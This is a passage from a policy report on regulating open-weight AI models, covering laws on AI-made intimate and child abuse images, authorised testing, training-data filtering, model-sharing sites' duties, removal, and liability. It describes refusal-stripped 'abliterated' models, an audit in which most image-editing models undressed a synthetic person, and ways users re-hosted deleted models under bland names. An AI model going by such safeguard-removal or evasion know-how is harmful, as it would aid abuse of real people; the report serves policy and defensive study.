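| A "nudification" tool | Illegal to make or supply since 29 June 2026 | Outside the Take It Down Act | Ban on such AI systems since 2 December 2026 |
| Failing to remove an intimate image | 48-hour duty enacted April 2026 | 48-hour duty since 19 May 2026 | General removal procedures for illegal content |

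*The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force Britain's offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one. In principle, the offence applies to users of open and closed models alike, but the police may never learn about an image that someone makes at home and keeps private. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing such images by June 2027, but it doesn't cover images that stay private. The IWF wants the EU to criminalise AI child sexual abuse material in all its forms (IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026)).

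Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and parallel sections for Scotland and Northern Ireland create an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a "thing" made or adapted for creating child abuse images. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which would include a LoRA. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence would close a gap in existing law by letting the police charge someone who has a model of a named victim but has saved no pictures. But the government still hadn't brought it into force in late August, four months after the act became law.

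Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or supply nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. The maximum sentence is three years. The section doesn't cover possession, so a person who downloads a tool commits no crime under it, though using the tool on someone without consent would be a crime under the earlier offence. The Home Office published non-statutory guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, more than three months after the offence took effect.

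The EU used product law. Its AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an explanation by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the amendments prohibit marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or one that generates child abuse material. The ban extends to realistic video and audio of an identifiable person (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). Edits that don't expose more of a person's body or change the nature of a sexual act don't count as manipulation, so software isn't a nudification tool merely because it adjusts the lighting in an existing picture.

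The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't contain this ban. EU governments and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than for breaking the rules for general-purpose models. But the Act's duties for users don't apply to someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law still has to deal with people who run downloaded models at home.

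The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, focuses on publication. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including a realistic AI fake, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence for publication is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since 19 May 2026, sites that mainly carry users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

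Britain has enacted a similar duty. Sites must remove reported intimate images within 48 hours and stop people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The amendment requires "proportionate systems and processes" to do this (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

Removal duties help with a picture that is spreading but do little about the model that made it. A woman who finds a LoRA of herself on a sharing site can't use the Take It Down Act to get it removed, because the act covers images and a LoRA isn't an image. An abuser may need only seconds to replace each image she does get removed. Offences that cover the model deal with this problem better and give a sharing site a clear legal reason to delete the model.

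### When a general-purpose model counts as an abuse tool

The British offence on abuse-image generators depends on purpose. It applies only to something "made or adapted for use" in creating such images, which includes a LoRA trained on abuse images but not Flux as its developer released it. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Most good image models can produce illegal images after some adaptation, so an offence based purely on capability would outlaw nearly all of them, along with their use in advertising and design.

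Some modified versions fall in between. Someone who removes an image model's safeguards so that it will draw any sexual scene has adapted it, but perhaps for legal adult pornography. A prosecutor would have to prove the purpose with other evidence, such as the training pictures, the file name, the advertising or customers' messages. The Oxford study suggests that uploaders already avoid explicit labels when a site's rules give them a reason to.

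People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. People who made or adapted one can't use that defence. A site that stores a user's upload is protected if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out.

The nudification offence uses a broader test, which is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker or supplier intended the tool for creating fake intimate images. A seller can't avoid liability by adding "for artistic use only" to a tool that is obviously for undressing people. The offence also covers tools for making images with the subject's consent. Consent is relevant only to a defence, which requires the accused to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without it.

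That defence is much easier for a hosted service to use than for someone who publishes weights. A service can check the identity of the person in the photo and ask for their agreement, but anyone who downloads a model can skip such a check. Publishing the weights of a model made for undressing people would therefore be very hard to defend. A developer of an ordinary image model shouldn't need the defence, but one that trained its model heavily on nudity and advertised it as "uncensored" would be taking a legal risk.

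In the EU, the new bans apply to AI systems and not to models, which usually need further parts, such as an interface, before anyone can use them. A website that digitally undresses people in photos is plainly a system, but it is less clear whether a LoRA on a sharing site is one, even if its only purpose is to make fake nudes. The Commission should clarify this in guidance. Otherwise, sellers could try to avoid the ban by distributing the model and leaving customers to install free software to run it.

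### Testing without committing a crime

A developer that tests whether its model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces one. Making such an image is an offence in Britain, even if the developer deletes it straight away. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the law blocks companies from running such tests, or at least exposes them to significant legal risk, and that developers therefore can't identify when their safeguards fail. A minister told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)).

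Britain's solution is to give authorised testers a defence. The scheme covers child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Secretary of State makes regulations, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve, and can then authorise particular people or organisations. The authorisation can carry conditions and fees, and ministers can suspend or withdraw it. The regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

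An earlier version of the bill allowed tests only to investigate suspected abuse-image generators. In November 2025 the government widened it to include tests of whether any technology could be used to make prohibited material, which is what the developer of an ordinary model needs to know. The act gives a tester no defence until the regulations are in force and the tester has an authorisation.

The scheme also permits testing but does not require it. Fees and paperwork may put off small developers, and careless developers have no reason to apply. A regulator could make authorised testing a condition of offering a hosted image service, where the developer can fix what the testers find. For open weights, a tampering test would probably show that people can adapt almost any capable image model for abuse. A more informative test would measure how much data and effort this takes, and whether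 the new model makes it easier than existing ones do.

Testers have less legal certainty in other countries. American federal law has no general exemption for testing AI models. It offers a narrow defence to someone who possessed fewer than three abuse images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This defence is useless for a test with thousands of prompts. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires states to punish possession "without right", which lets them make exceptions for scientific or similar purposes. A developer may therefore need separate legal advice for each country where its testers work.

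Developers can avoid most of the legal risk by testing a model's relevant abilities separately. They can check whether it produces nude adults and whether it produces realistic children in ordinary scenes. If it does both, they should assume that someone can combine them. This test can't prove that a safeguard works, but it is inexpensive and likely to overstate the risk if it is wrong. It makes sense as the default, with authorised testers doing the smaller number of direct tests.

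### Whether developers can clean their training data

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to nearly 6 billion captioned pictures that a German nonprofit had collected from the web. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one suspected image per 1.8 million links, but some were photographs of real children being abused. The nonprofit withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed.

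The clean-up didn't affect models that were already trained. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on part of LAION-5B, still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues did their study. A duty to filter therefore has to apply before training.

Developers can check their data for known abuse images by comparing it with lists of hashes kept by child-protection organisations, so nobody has to look at the images. If one machine checks 1,000 images a second, 100 machines can check 5.85 billion in about 16 hours. The main obstacle for small developers and academics may be getting access to the lists, which the organisations share cautiously.

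Finding new images, which aren't on any list, requires a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a dataset of 5.85 billion pictures contains 10,000 abuse images, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the innocent pictures. It would flag 9,500 abuse images and about 5.85 million harmless pictures. Only about one flagged picture in 600 would be illegal, so the classifier would be far too inaccurate for finding images to report to the police. It is acceptable for filtering training data, because the developer can delete everything flagged and lose only about 0.1% of the dataset. Since the classifier would still miss 500 abuse images, a law should require a specified procedure rather than a perfectly clean dataset.

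Filtering protects victims from having pictures of their abuse used again, which is reason enough to require it. It does less to limit what a model can produce, because a model that has learned from legal pictures of nude adults and clothed children may be able to combine the two. A developer can go further and leave out all sexual images, as Stability AI largely did for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Users complained, the company relaxed the filter in the next version, and the older models remained available. Someone can also teach a model a particular person's face with about 20 photographs, far less material than an attacker needed to restore the filtered biology in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

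A workable duty would require developers, and the organisations that compile datasets for them, to check images against current hash lists, delete any that match or that a classifier flags, and record which lists they used and how many items they removed. The EU's public summary of training data would be a natural place to publish those figures. Auditors would also need legal protection. Britain's testing defence concerns tests of technology, so it doesn't obviously cover a researcher who opens suspected images in a dataset. Thiel's team used hashes and classifiers and left the viewing to child-protection specialists. A law that required audits could require the same division of work.

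## Duties of sites and companies that distribute models

A person who uploads a dangerous model may be anonymous, and the people who download it may live anywhere. The sites and companies that distribute it are easier for a regulator to identify and fine. But they differ greatly in what they know about the models they handle, so a duty that suits one may be impossible for another to meet.

### What each distributor can see and do

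A model-sharing site stores files and records which account uploaded a model, how the uploader described it and how often people downloaded it. It has no record of what they did with it afterwards. A hosting service receives every prompt, so it can filter requests or close accounts.

Cloud companies, which rent out machines, know who is paying and how much hardware they use. They don't normally inspect what customers run, and customers such as hospitals and banks wouldn't accept such inspection. An app store can remove a finished product, such as an app that undresses people in photos, but this doesn't remove the model behind the app from wherever it is available.

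Hugging Face is both a sharing site and a host, because it offers "Spaces", demos that let visitors run a model in their browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes an audit of popular Spaces by the nonprofit AI Forensics. The auditors collected up to 100 Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. When the auditors asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a computer-generated person, seven did.

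The auditors also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded prompts but returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests. About 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual ones, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. The auditors didn't record who sent each request, so a few users may have sent many of them. Even so, a host that looked at its prompts would have noticed the problem within days, while a site that only offered the same models for download would have had no prompts to look at.

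### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers companies that store content for other people, including sharing sites and cloud companies. Crowell's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024) explains that these companies don't have to search for illegal content, but they must let people report it, and users can challenge removals. A sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge of illegal content, and a company that has such knowledge and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for acting, whereas Britain and the US chose 48 hours for intimate images, as *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out.

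The DSA's strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face probably has fewer. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) gives a figure of 18 million users worldwide, although the legal count also includes visitors without accounts. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) argues that user numbers understate the influence of such sites, because a fairly small group of developers downloads the models and then uses them in ways that affect many other people.

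The EU AI Act applies even less to distributors. Its legal category of "distributor" covers finished AI systems, and most of the duties concern high-risk uses such as recruitment. A site that only stores someone else's weights has essentially no duties under the Act. Gorwa and Veale note that EU market-surveillance law lets AI regulators order takedowns, though it is unclear how far this applies to a bare model. A Space is more plausibly a system, so the ban on nudification systems could cover one. After the AI Forensics audit, the European Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to both laws (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

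Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users can encounter content uploaded by other users. Its definition of content includes data of any kind, so model files probably qualify. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

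In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes, copyright claims or some sex-trafficking cases. It also applies only to information that someone else provided, so it is a weaker defence for a hosting service whose own machines generate text or images.

| Distributor | EU | Britain | US |
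|---|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing site | Act on reports of illegal content | Assess the risk of illegal content and remove it | Broad immunity for users' uploads, with a 48-hour duty for intimate images |
| Hosting service | Ban on nudification systems, but no general duty to filter | Depends mainly on whether users can share content | No general federal duty to filter, but weaker immunity |
| Cloud company | Act on reports of illegal content | Mostly outside the Online Safety Act | No general duty to check customers, apart from sanctions and export controls |
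| App store | Act on reports of illegal content, with extra duties for the largest | Mostly outside the Online Safety Act | Broad immunity for other companies' apps |

None of these laws requires a distributor to remove a lawful model because it is too dangerous. A version of GLM-5.3 without refusals is generally legal to share in all three places, however good it is at hacking. There may be an exception if the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information connected with any breach of EU law, so someone could argue that the remaining copies are illegal content. The Commission should say whether it accepts that argument before it needs to rely on it.

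### The sites' own rules

Because the law requires so little, the sites' own policies decide most cases. Hugging Face bans sexual content that involves minors or was made without the subject's consent. It also bans content designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. Before uploading a model, users must take steps to minimise the risk of it producing child abuse or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove a model or suspend an account. Users can complain, and those in the EU can take the dispute to an independent body.

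Hugging Face's policy doesn't clearly ban models altered to stop refusing requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another version by the same uploader with a more neutral name, and didn't answer questions about why it treated the two differently.

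Gorwa and Veale describe three grounds on which a site could remove a model: the uploader's intended use, past misuse, or likely misuse. Hugging Face's October decision seems to rest on the first. Intended use is the easiest to check, because moderators can read the model's name and description, but an uploader can evade the rule by choosing a blander name. GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, considers more of the context, including how a project is configured and marketed, according to its *Synthetic media and AI tools*.

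A rule against every model without refusals would be simpler, but it would also affect people with good reasons to use one. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model "into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but distinguishes that from offering the altered model to everyone. The distinction matters most for models with dangerous abilities, such as GLM-5.3. An altered version of it gives unskilled attackers something they couldn't easily have made, while a small model that answers everything is mostly a nuisance.

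Hugging Face's policy may also change under a new owner. Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for $12.93 billion, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the deal should close in the first half of 2027. Nvidia has campaigned against restricting open models, and because it sells the chips that run them, it would have little commercial reason to remove popular ones voluntarily.

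### Two removals

In late August 2024, the start-up Runway deleted the main download page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, along with its other models there. Runway had helped develop the model and had published it on the site in 2022. It said only that it no longer maintained a presence on Hugging Face. The model's training data had come from LAION-5B, in which Thiel had found child abuse images eight months earlier, but Runway didn't give that as its reason.

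When Runway removed the model, programs that fetched it from Runway's address stopped working. Other users put identical copies on Hugging Face, which the licence allowed, and developers changed the address in their code. The removal caused some inconvenience but hardly reduced the model's availability, and the model was still very popular in the data that Hawkins and colleagues collected up to the end of that year. Hugging Face could easily have found the copies by their hashes, but it had no legal duty to look for them.

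Civitai went much further in May 2025, banning all models that imitate real people, whether or not they were sexual, after payment companies objected to sexual content on the site. Civitai had become the main source of such models, and it gave uploaders a short time to save their work. Its card processor dropped it that month anyway, because the site still allowed other adult content.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Users had already begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord, and someone wrote software to move models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that over 5,000 had reappeared there by July. They had names like "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. A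 separate website matched each model's old Civitai name, link and hash to the new copy.

That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, though more copies may have survived elsewhere. The rest became harder to find, and a casual user who didn't know about the index would probably have thought the models were gone. The archivists' index also shows how Hugging Face could have removed the copies. The researchers had a list of the hashes of all the deleted models, and a site can automatically compare such a list with its own files.

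The payment companies achieved more in a few weeks than any regulator had, but they are a poor substitute for regulation. They don't have to publish their reasons or hear appeals, and they can object to lawful content as easily as to abuse.

### Whether removal works

Tony Peng's claim that published weights spread around the world within minutes is roughly true of small and medium-sized models. At a billion bits per second, a fast home connection, a 120-gigabyte model takes

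(120 × 10^9 × 8) / 10^9 = 960 seconds, or 16 minutes.

By the same calculation, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 terabytes take nearly seven hours to download. Data centres have much faster connections, while few private users have enough storage for a file of that size.

MacCarthy replies that most people depend on a few services that a government can regulate, and that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't want to look for it. Downloads are concentrated on a few popular models, which supports this argument. So does the Civitai episode, in which most of the deleted models didn't reappear on the obvious alternative site.

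Copies persist, however. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals existed within months of its release. Some users also prepare for removals. 박 (2026), in *LibreAGI*, describes a members-only archive that shares models directly between members' computers and gives members extra credit for keeping the rarest ones. On 30 November it held 33 models, 23 of them without refusals, and the originals were all still on Hugging Face. The archive publishes the information another site would need to rebuild it.

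These archives are less robust than they sound. Pirate Face, one such public project, promises downloads that nobody can take down, but one to nine people were sharing each of the popular models on its front page, and a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model had one. If that person switches off the computer, the download stops unless the original is still on Hugging Face. Volunteers may not be able to replace a commercial site for very large models, at least while the original is available and they have little reason to try.

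Peng and MacCarthy are therefore each right about a different group of users. Removing abuse-image tools is worthwhile because each casual user who gives up may mean one fewer victim. Removal protects much less against a biological weapon, since a single determined user who saved the model before it was removed is enough to cause the harm.

### Duties a regulator could add

The least costly new duty would be to remove models on an official list. A regulator that found a model too dangerous would publish the model's hash and the reasons for listing it, and every sharing site would have to delete matching files and block new uploads of them. Reports from the public shouldn't oblige sites to remove lawful models, because a competitor or campaign group could use them to suppress a model it disliked. The list's main weakness is that a slightly altered copy of a model wouldn't match it.

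A regulator could require uploaders to label each modified model with the original it came from, so that a warning about the original would automatically appear on every labelled version. Hugging Face already lets uploaders name the model they started from. Sites could check for missing labels by comparing models' weights, since light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values. This would expose many uploaders who left the label out. Someone with enough skill could rearrange the weights to defeat the comparison without changing the model's behaviour, but most people who modify models have no reason to hide which one they used.

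A regulator could also require sharing sites to gate some downloads. A gate that requires only a click, like the one on the altered GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face left up, is nearly worthless. Verifying each researcher, as Özcan and colleagues propose, can work only if the model was never freely available. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the same think tank, also suggests protecting the specialised data that people need to make a model dangerous, which may be harder to obtain than the model. Hugging Face, which hosts about 500,000 datasets, could gate the few that would help someone restore biological knowledge that was filtered out of a model.

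Customer checks make more sense for companies that run models or rent out hardware. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. A narrower rule could apply only to customers who rent enough chips to run the largest models, about 16 at once for Kimi K3. That would spare most small businesses but miss everyone who uses a smaller model. Criminals can also get around identity checks by buying from resellers, which the NCSC has already seen them do with hosted models. Hosts would therefore also need to watch for accounts that serve many hidden users.

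Requiring hosts to use filters would probably do the most good for the least burden, because hosts already receive the prompts. The few Hugging Face Spaces with filters mostly used a free checker that comes with Stable Diffusion and takes only a few lines of code to add. The law could require any host that offers a capable image model to the public to check both requests and results, and could require similar checks on text models for serious hacking and biological requests. Verified security teams would need an exemption, or they would face the same refusals that Hugging Face's staff met in July. Filters wouldn't affect people who run their own copies, but many people can't do that with a large model.

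Shultz and colleagues would extend duties of care to app stores, payment companies and the firms that register website names. These duties are well suited to regulating commercial nudification services, which need customers to find and pay them, but would achieve little against free downloads.

### A model found dangerous after a week

Suppose a developer publishes a model with 120 billion parameters. A week later, a government institute finds that the model can break into well-defended company networks after two days of cheap fine-tuning. By then, people have downloaded it 100,000 times and uploaded 80 modified versions, 60 of which are labeled as derived from the original.

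The institute would presumably tell the developer first. No general rule requires it to tell the sharing sites or hosts, and no single office exists to pass the warning on. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's children's commissioner referred the AI Forensics audit to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. Hugging Face publishes a contact address for EU authorities, but a regulator should have a tested list of contacts at all the main distributors before it needs one.

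The institute should give the model's hashes privately to the large sites and hosts, agree on a time for them all to act, and publish its findings afterwards. If it published straight away, anyone who wanted the model for an attack could download it before the sites and hosts acted.

At that time the developer could delete its own page and stop offering the model through its API. Hugging Face could remove the original, its exact copies and the 60 labelled versions within hours, then compare weights to look for the other 20. Hosting companies could stop running the model and search the past week's logs for attacks. Cloud companies could warn their customers, but most of these companies couldn't tell which customers were using the model. Nearly all of this would be voluntary, since the model isn't illegal. If the model were a systemic-risk model, the EU's AI Office could ask the developer to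 withdraw it, but it probably couldn't do so within days.

Even if only one in a thousand of the 100,000 downloads left a copy with someone willing to share it, there would be 100 such copies. The model takes up 120 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it could run on two high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each, which a criminal could rent by the hour under another name. Most businesses would switch to another model within a few weeks. The most useful measure against the people who kept a copy would be the institute's advice to network defenders about which weaknesses the model exploits and how to close them.

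## Liability for harm done with a released model

Fines for breaking AI safety laws go to the government, so a person injured in an attack carried out with a released model usually has to sue somebody to recover medical bills and lost wages. Civil liability applies only after the harm, but the prospect of paying damages can influence a developer's decision before release, even if no regulator notices the model in time. Its main weakness with open-weight models is that the people most at fault are often anonymous or have no money.

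### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the damage. American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant was careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average:

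B < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of harm without and with it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could filter its training data and run a tampering test for $3 million, and this would cut the chance of a $1 billion attack from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is $5 million, so skipping the precaution would be careless. If the chance fell only to 0.9%, the saving would be $1 million and the developer could reasonably skip it. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, but evidence about whether a safeguard works would matter a good deal in court. Moonshot's cuts to cyberattack material, for example, reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability only modestly.

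A claim for defective design focuses on the product, and in many American states the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. A claim for failure to warn requires showing that the developer knew or should have known about a risk and that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. A failure-to-warn claim rarely helps the victim of a crime, because the criminal would have ignored the warning. It is more useful when a developer did not tell a business that its model was easy to hijack, and the business then installed the model.

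Under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The claimant may also be able to rely on the breach of a statutory duty, such as a duty to test. Some statutes let injured people sue for a breach. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, but a victim could still try to use a breach as evidence of negligence.

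No court seems to have decided whether publishing a dangerous open-weight model is negligent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reported in July that there was no precedent. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a copyright case about the open-weight model Stable Diffusion, the High Court in London held that the model wasn't an "infringing copy" of its training pictures because the weights don't store them. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is closer to personal injury. A mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used a hosted chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the app's design go ahead, but the parties settled before trial.

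### Why open weights make these claims harder

The immediate cause of the injury is often a crime by someone the developer has never met. American courts often treat a stranger's crime as breaking the link between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. They make an exception if the defendant's conduct was careless because it raised the risk of such a crime, as when a hotel fails to repair a lock and a burglar attacks a guest. A victim would argue that publishing a model with strong hacking skills is similar. English courts are more reluctant to hold a defendant liable for harm a stranger caused deliberately, though they may if the defendant created the danger.

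The victim also has to show that the injury wouldn't have happened without the release. If the attacker could have used another open model of similar ability, the developer can argue that its release made no difference. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and its flaw is still that the first developer to publish a dangerous capability is exposed to claims, while later developers can point to the first release. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened without this model, though a court might reply that the attacker did use it.

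Proving which model the attacker used may be even harder. If the attacker ran it on their own machine, the developer has no logs, and the victim depends on the police finding the weights and matching their hash. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to market share, because the women couldn't tell which company had made the pills. That drug was essentially identical whoever made it, but open-weight models differ too much for courts to extend this approach to them easily.

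Once the victim has identified the model, though, its openness helps their case. An expert can download the same weights and test whether the model could have carried out the attack, whereas a hosted model may have changed or disappeared by the time of the trial. The developer's test records are also useful, since they show what the developer knew before release.

Licences usually provide a model "as is" and disclaim all liability. These terms may prevent a company that accepted the licence from recovering its losses from the developer, but they don't bind an injured person who never agreed to them. Mishcon de Reya makes the same point about terms of service.

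### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Amazon's Ergo all came out earlier, so the 1985 directive presumably still governs claims about them, though it left unclear whether software was a product. A substantially modified version released after that date could fall under the new directive.

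Under the new directive, software is a product whether people download it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful. The directive excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and a developer might argue that bare weights are only information. That argument looks weak once someone builds the weights into a working service, because a product's components can be intangible.

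Under the directive, only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. They can't claim for property used only for work or for purely financial loss. A business that loses millions to an AI-assisted cyberattack therefore has no claim, but a patient injured because the same attack disabled a hospital may have one. A woman depicted in a fake nude would need medical evidence of psychological harm, since a breach of privacy alone doesn't count.

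Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts take account of foreseeable misuse if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The directive gives the examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. A criminal using a model to hack a hospital is very different, and the developer would argue that the model followed instructions competently and was not defective. The directive is therefore much better suited to accidents, such as a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose, than to deliberate attacks.

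The rules make it easier for claimants to prove a defect. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A claimant could argue that the AI Act's testing duties are such requirements. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or its link to the damage is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

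A third party's crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. A contract can't limit that liability, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. This defence would be weak for an open-weight developer that relied on its model's refusals, because researchers have published many demonstrations of how to remove refusals.

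### Free and modified models in the EU

The Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby is therefore exempt, and in principle a nonprofit is too. Uploading the software to a public repository doesn't count as putting it on the market unless the upload is part of a commercial activity.

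But a free release can still be commercial, because the directive expressly covers products that a business supplies free of charge. Moonshot gives away Kimi's weights but sells access to the same models through its API, so a court could well see the free release as part of its business. A developer that collects personal data in exchange for the download, other than to improve security or compatibility, would also lose the exclusion. Most leading open-weight models come from companies, so the exclusion probably protects few of their developers.

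If a company builds a non-commercial open-source model into a product, the company, not the model's developer, is liable for defects in the model. This is sensible because the company chose the model, can test it for the intended use and earns money from the product. If the model comes from a commercial developer, the victim can sue both the company and the developer for the full amount. A small developer can make the company agree not to recover the money from the developer, but the victim can still sue the developer.

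Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as a manufacturer. Open licences complicate this rule because the directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it, and a permissive licence authorises everyone to modify the model. On a literal reading, the developer could remain liable for versions it has never seen, while the people who made them escape liability. Courts may avoid that result by holding that a general permission isn't control, but the text doesn't rule out the literal reading.

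The definition of "substantial modification" could favor careless developers. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee it. A careful developer that tests its model with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has foreseen that change, so it might keep a liability that a careless developer could pass to the modifier. Courts could prevent this by asking which changes a competent risk assessment would have foreseen, but the EU would do better to correct the definition.

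Under the directive, a manufacturer isn't normally liable for a defect that appears after a product goes on sale, but it can be if it fails to supply a safety update while it still controls the product. The ability to supply updates counts as control. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't install it on anyone's machine. A reasonable court might require the developer to publish the fix and hold a commercial host responsible for not installing it.

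When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A European company that first offers a foreign model on the EU market could be its importer. If there is no importer or representative, the victim can ask a distributor to name either a responsible party in the EU or the distributor's own supplier. A distributor that can't do so within a month becomes liable. The AI Act exempts qualifying open-source providers from appointing a representative, so this fallback could matter more for open models than for other software.

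Fallback liability is less likely to affect Hugging Face when it only stores other people's uploads. An online platform has this liability only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and gives the impression that it, or someone under its control, supplies the product. A free download from a clearly named uploader doesn't fit that description well. Hugging Face would be more exposed if it ran a model as a service under its own name.

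In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that depend on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so national negligence law still governs most claims by businesses and most claims for purely financial loss. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for EU rules after the recent incidents with AI agents. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved. Those gaps are particularly wide for open-weight models, because a hacked company may need to show fault by a developer,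 a modifier and a host in three countries.

### American bills

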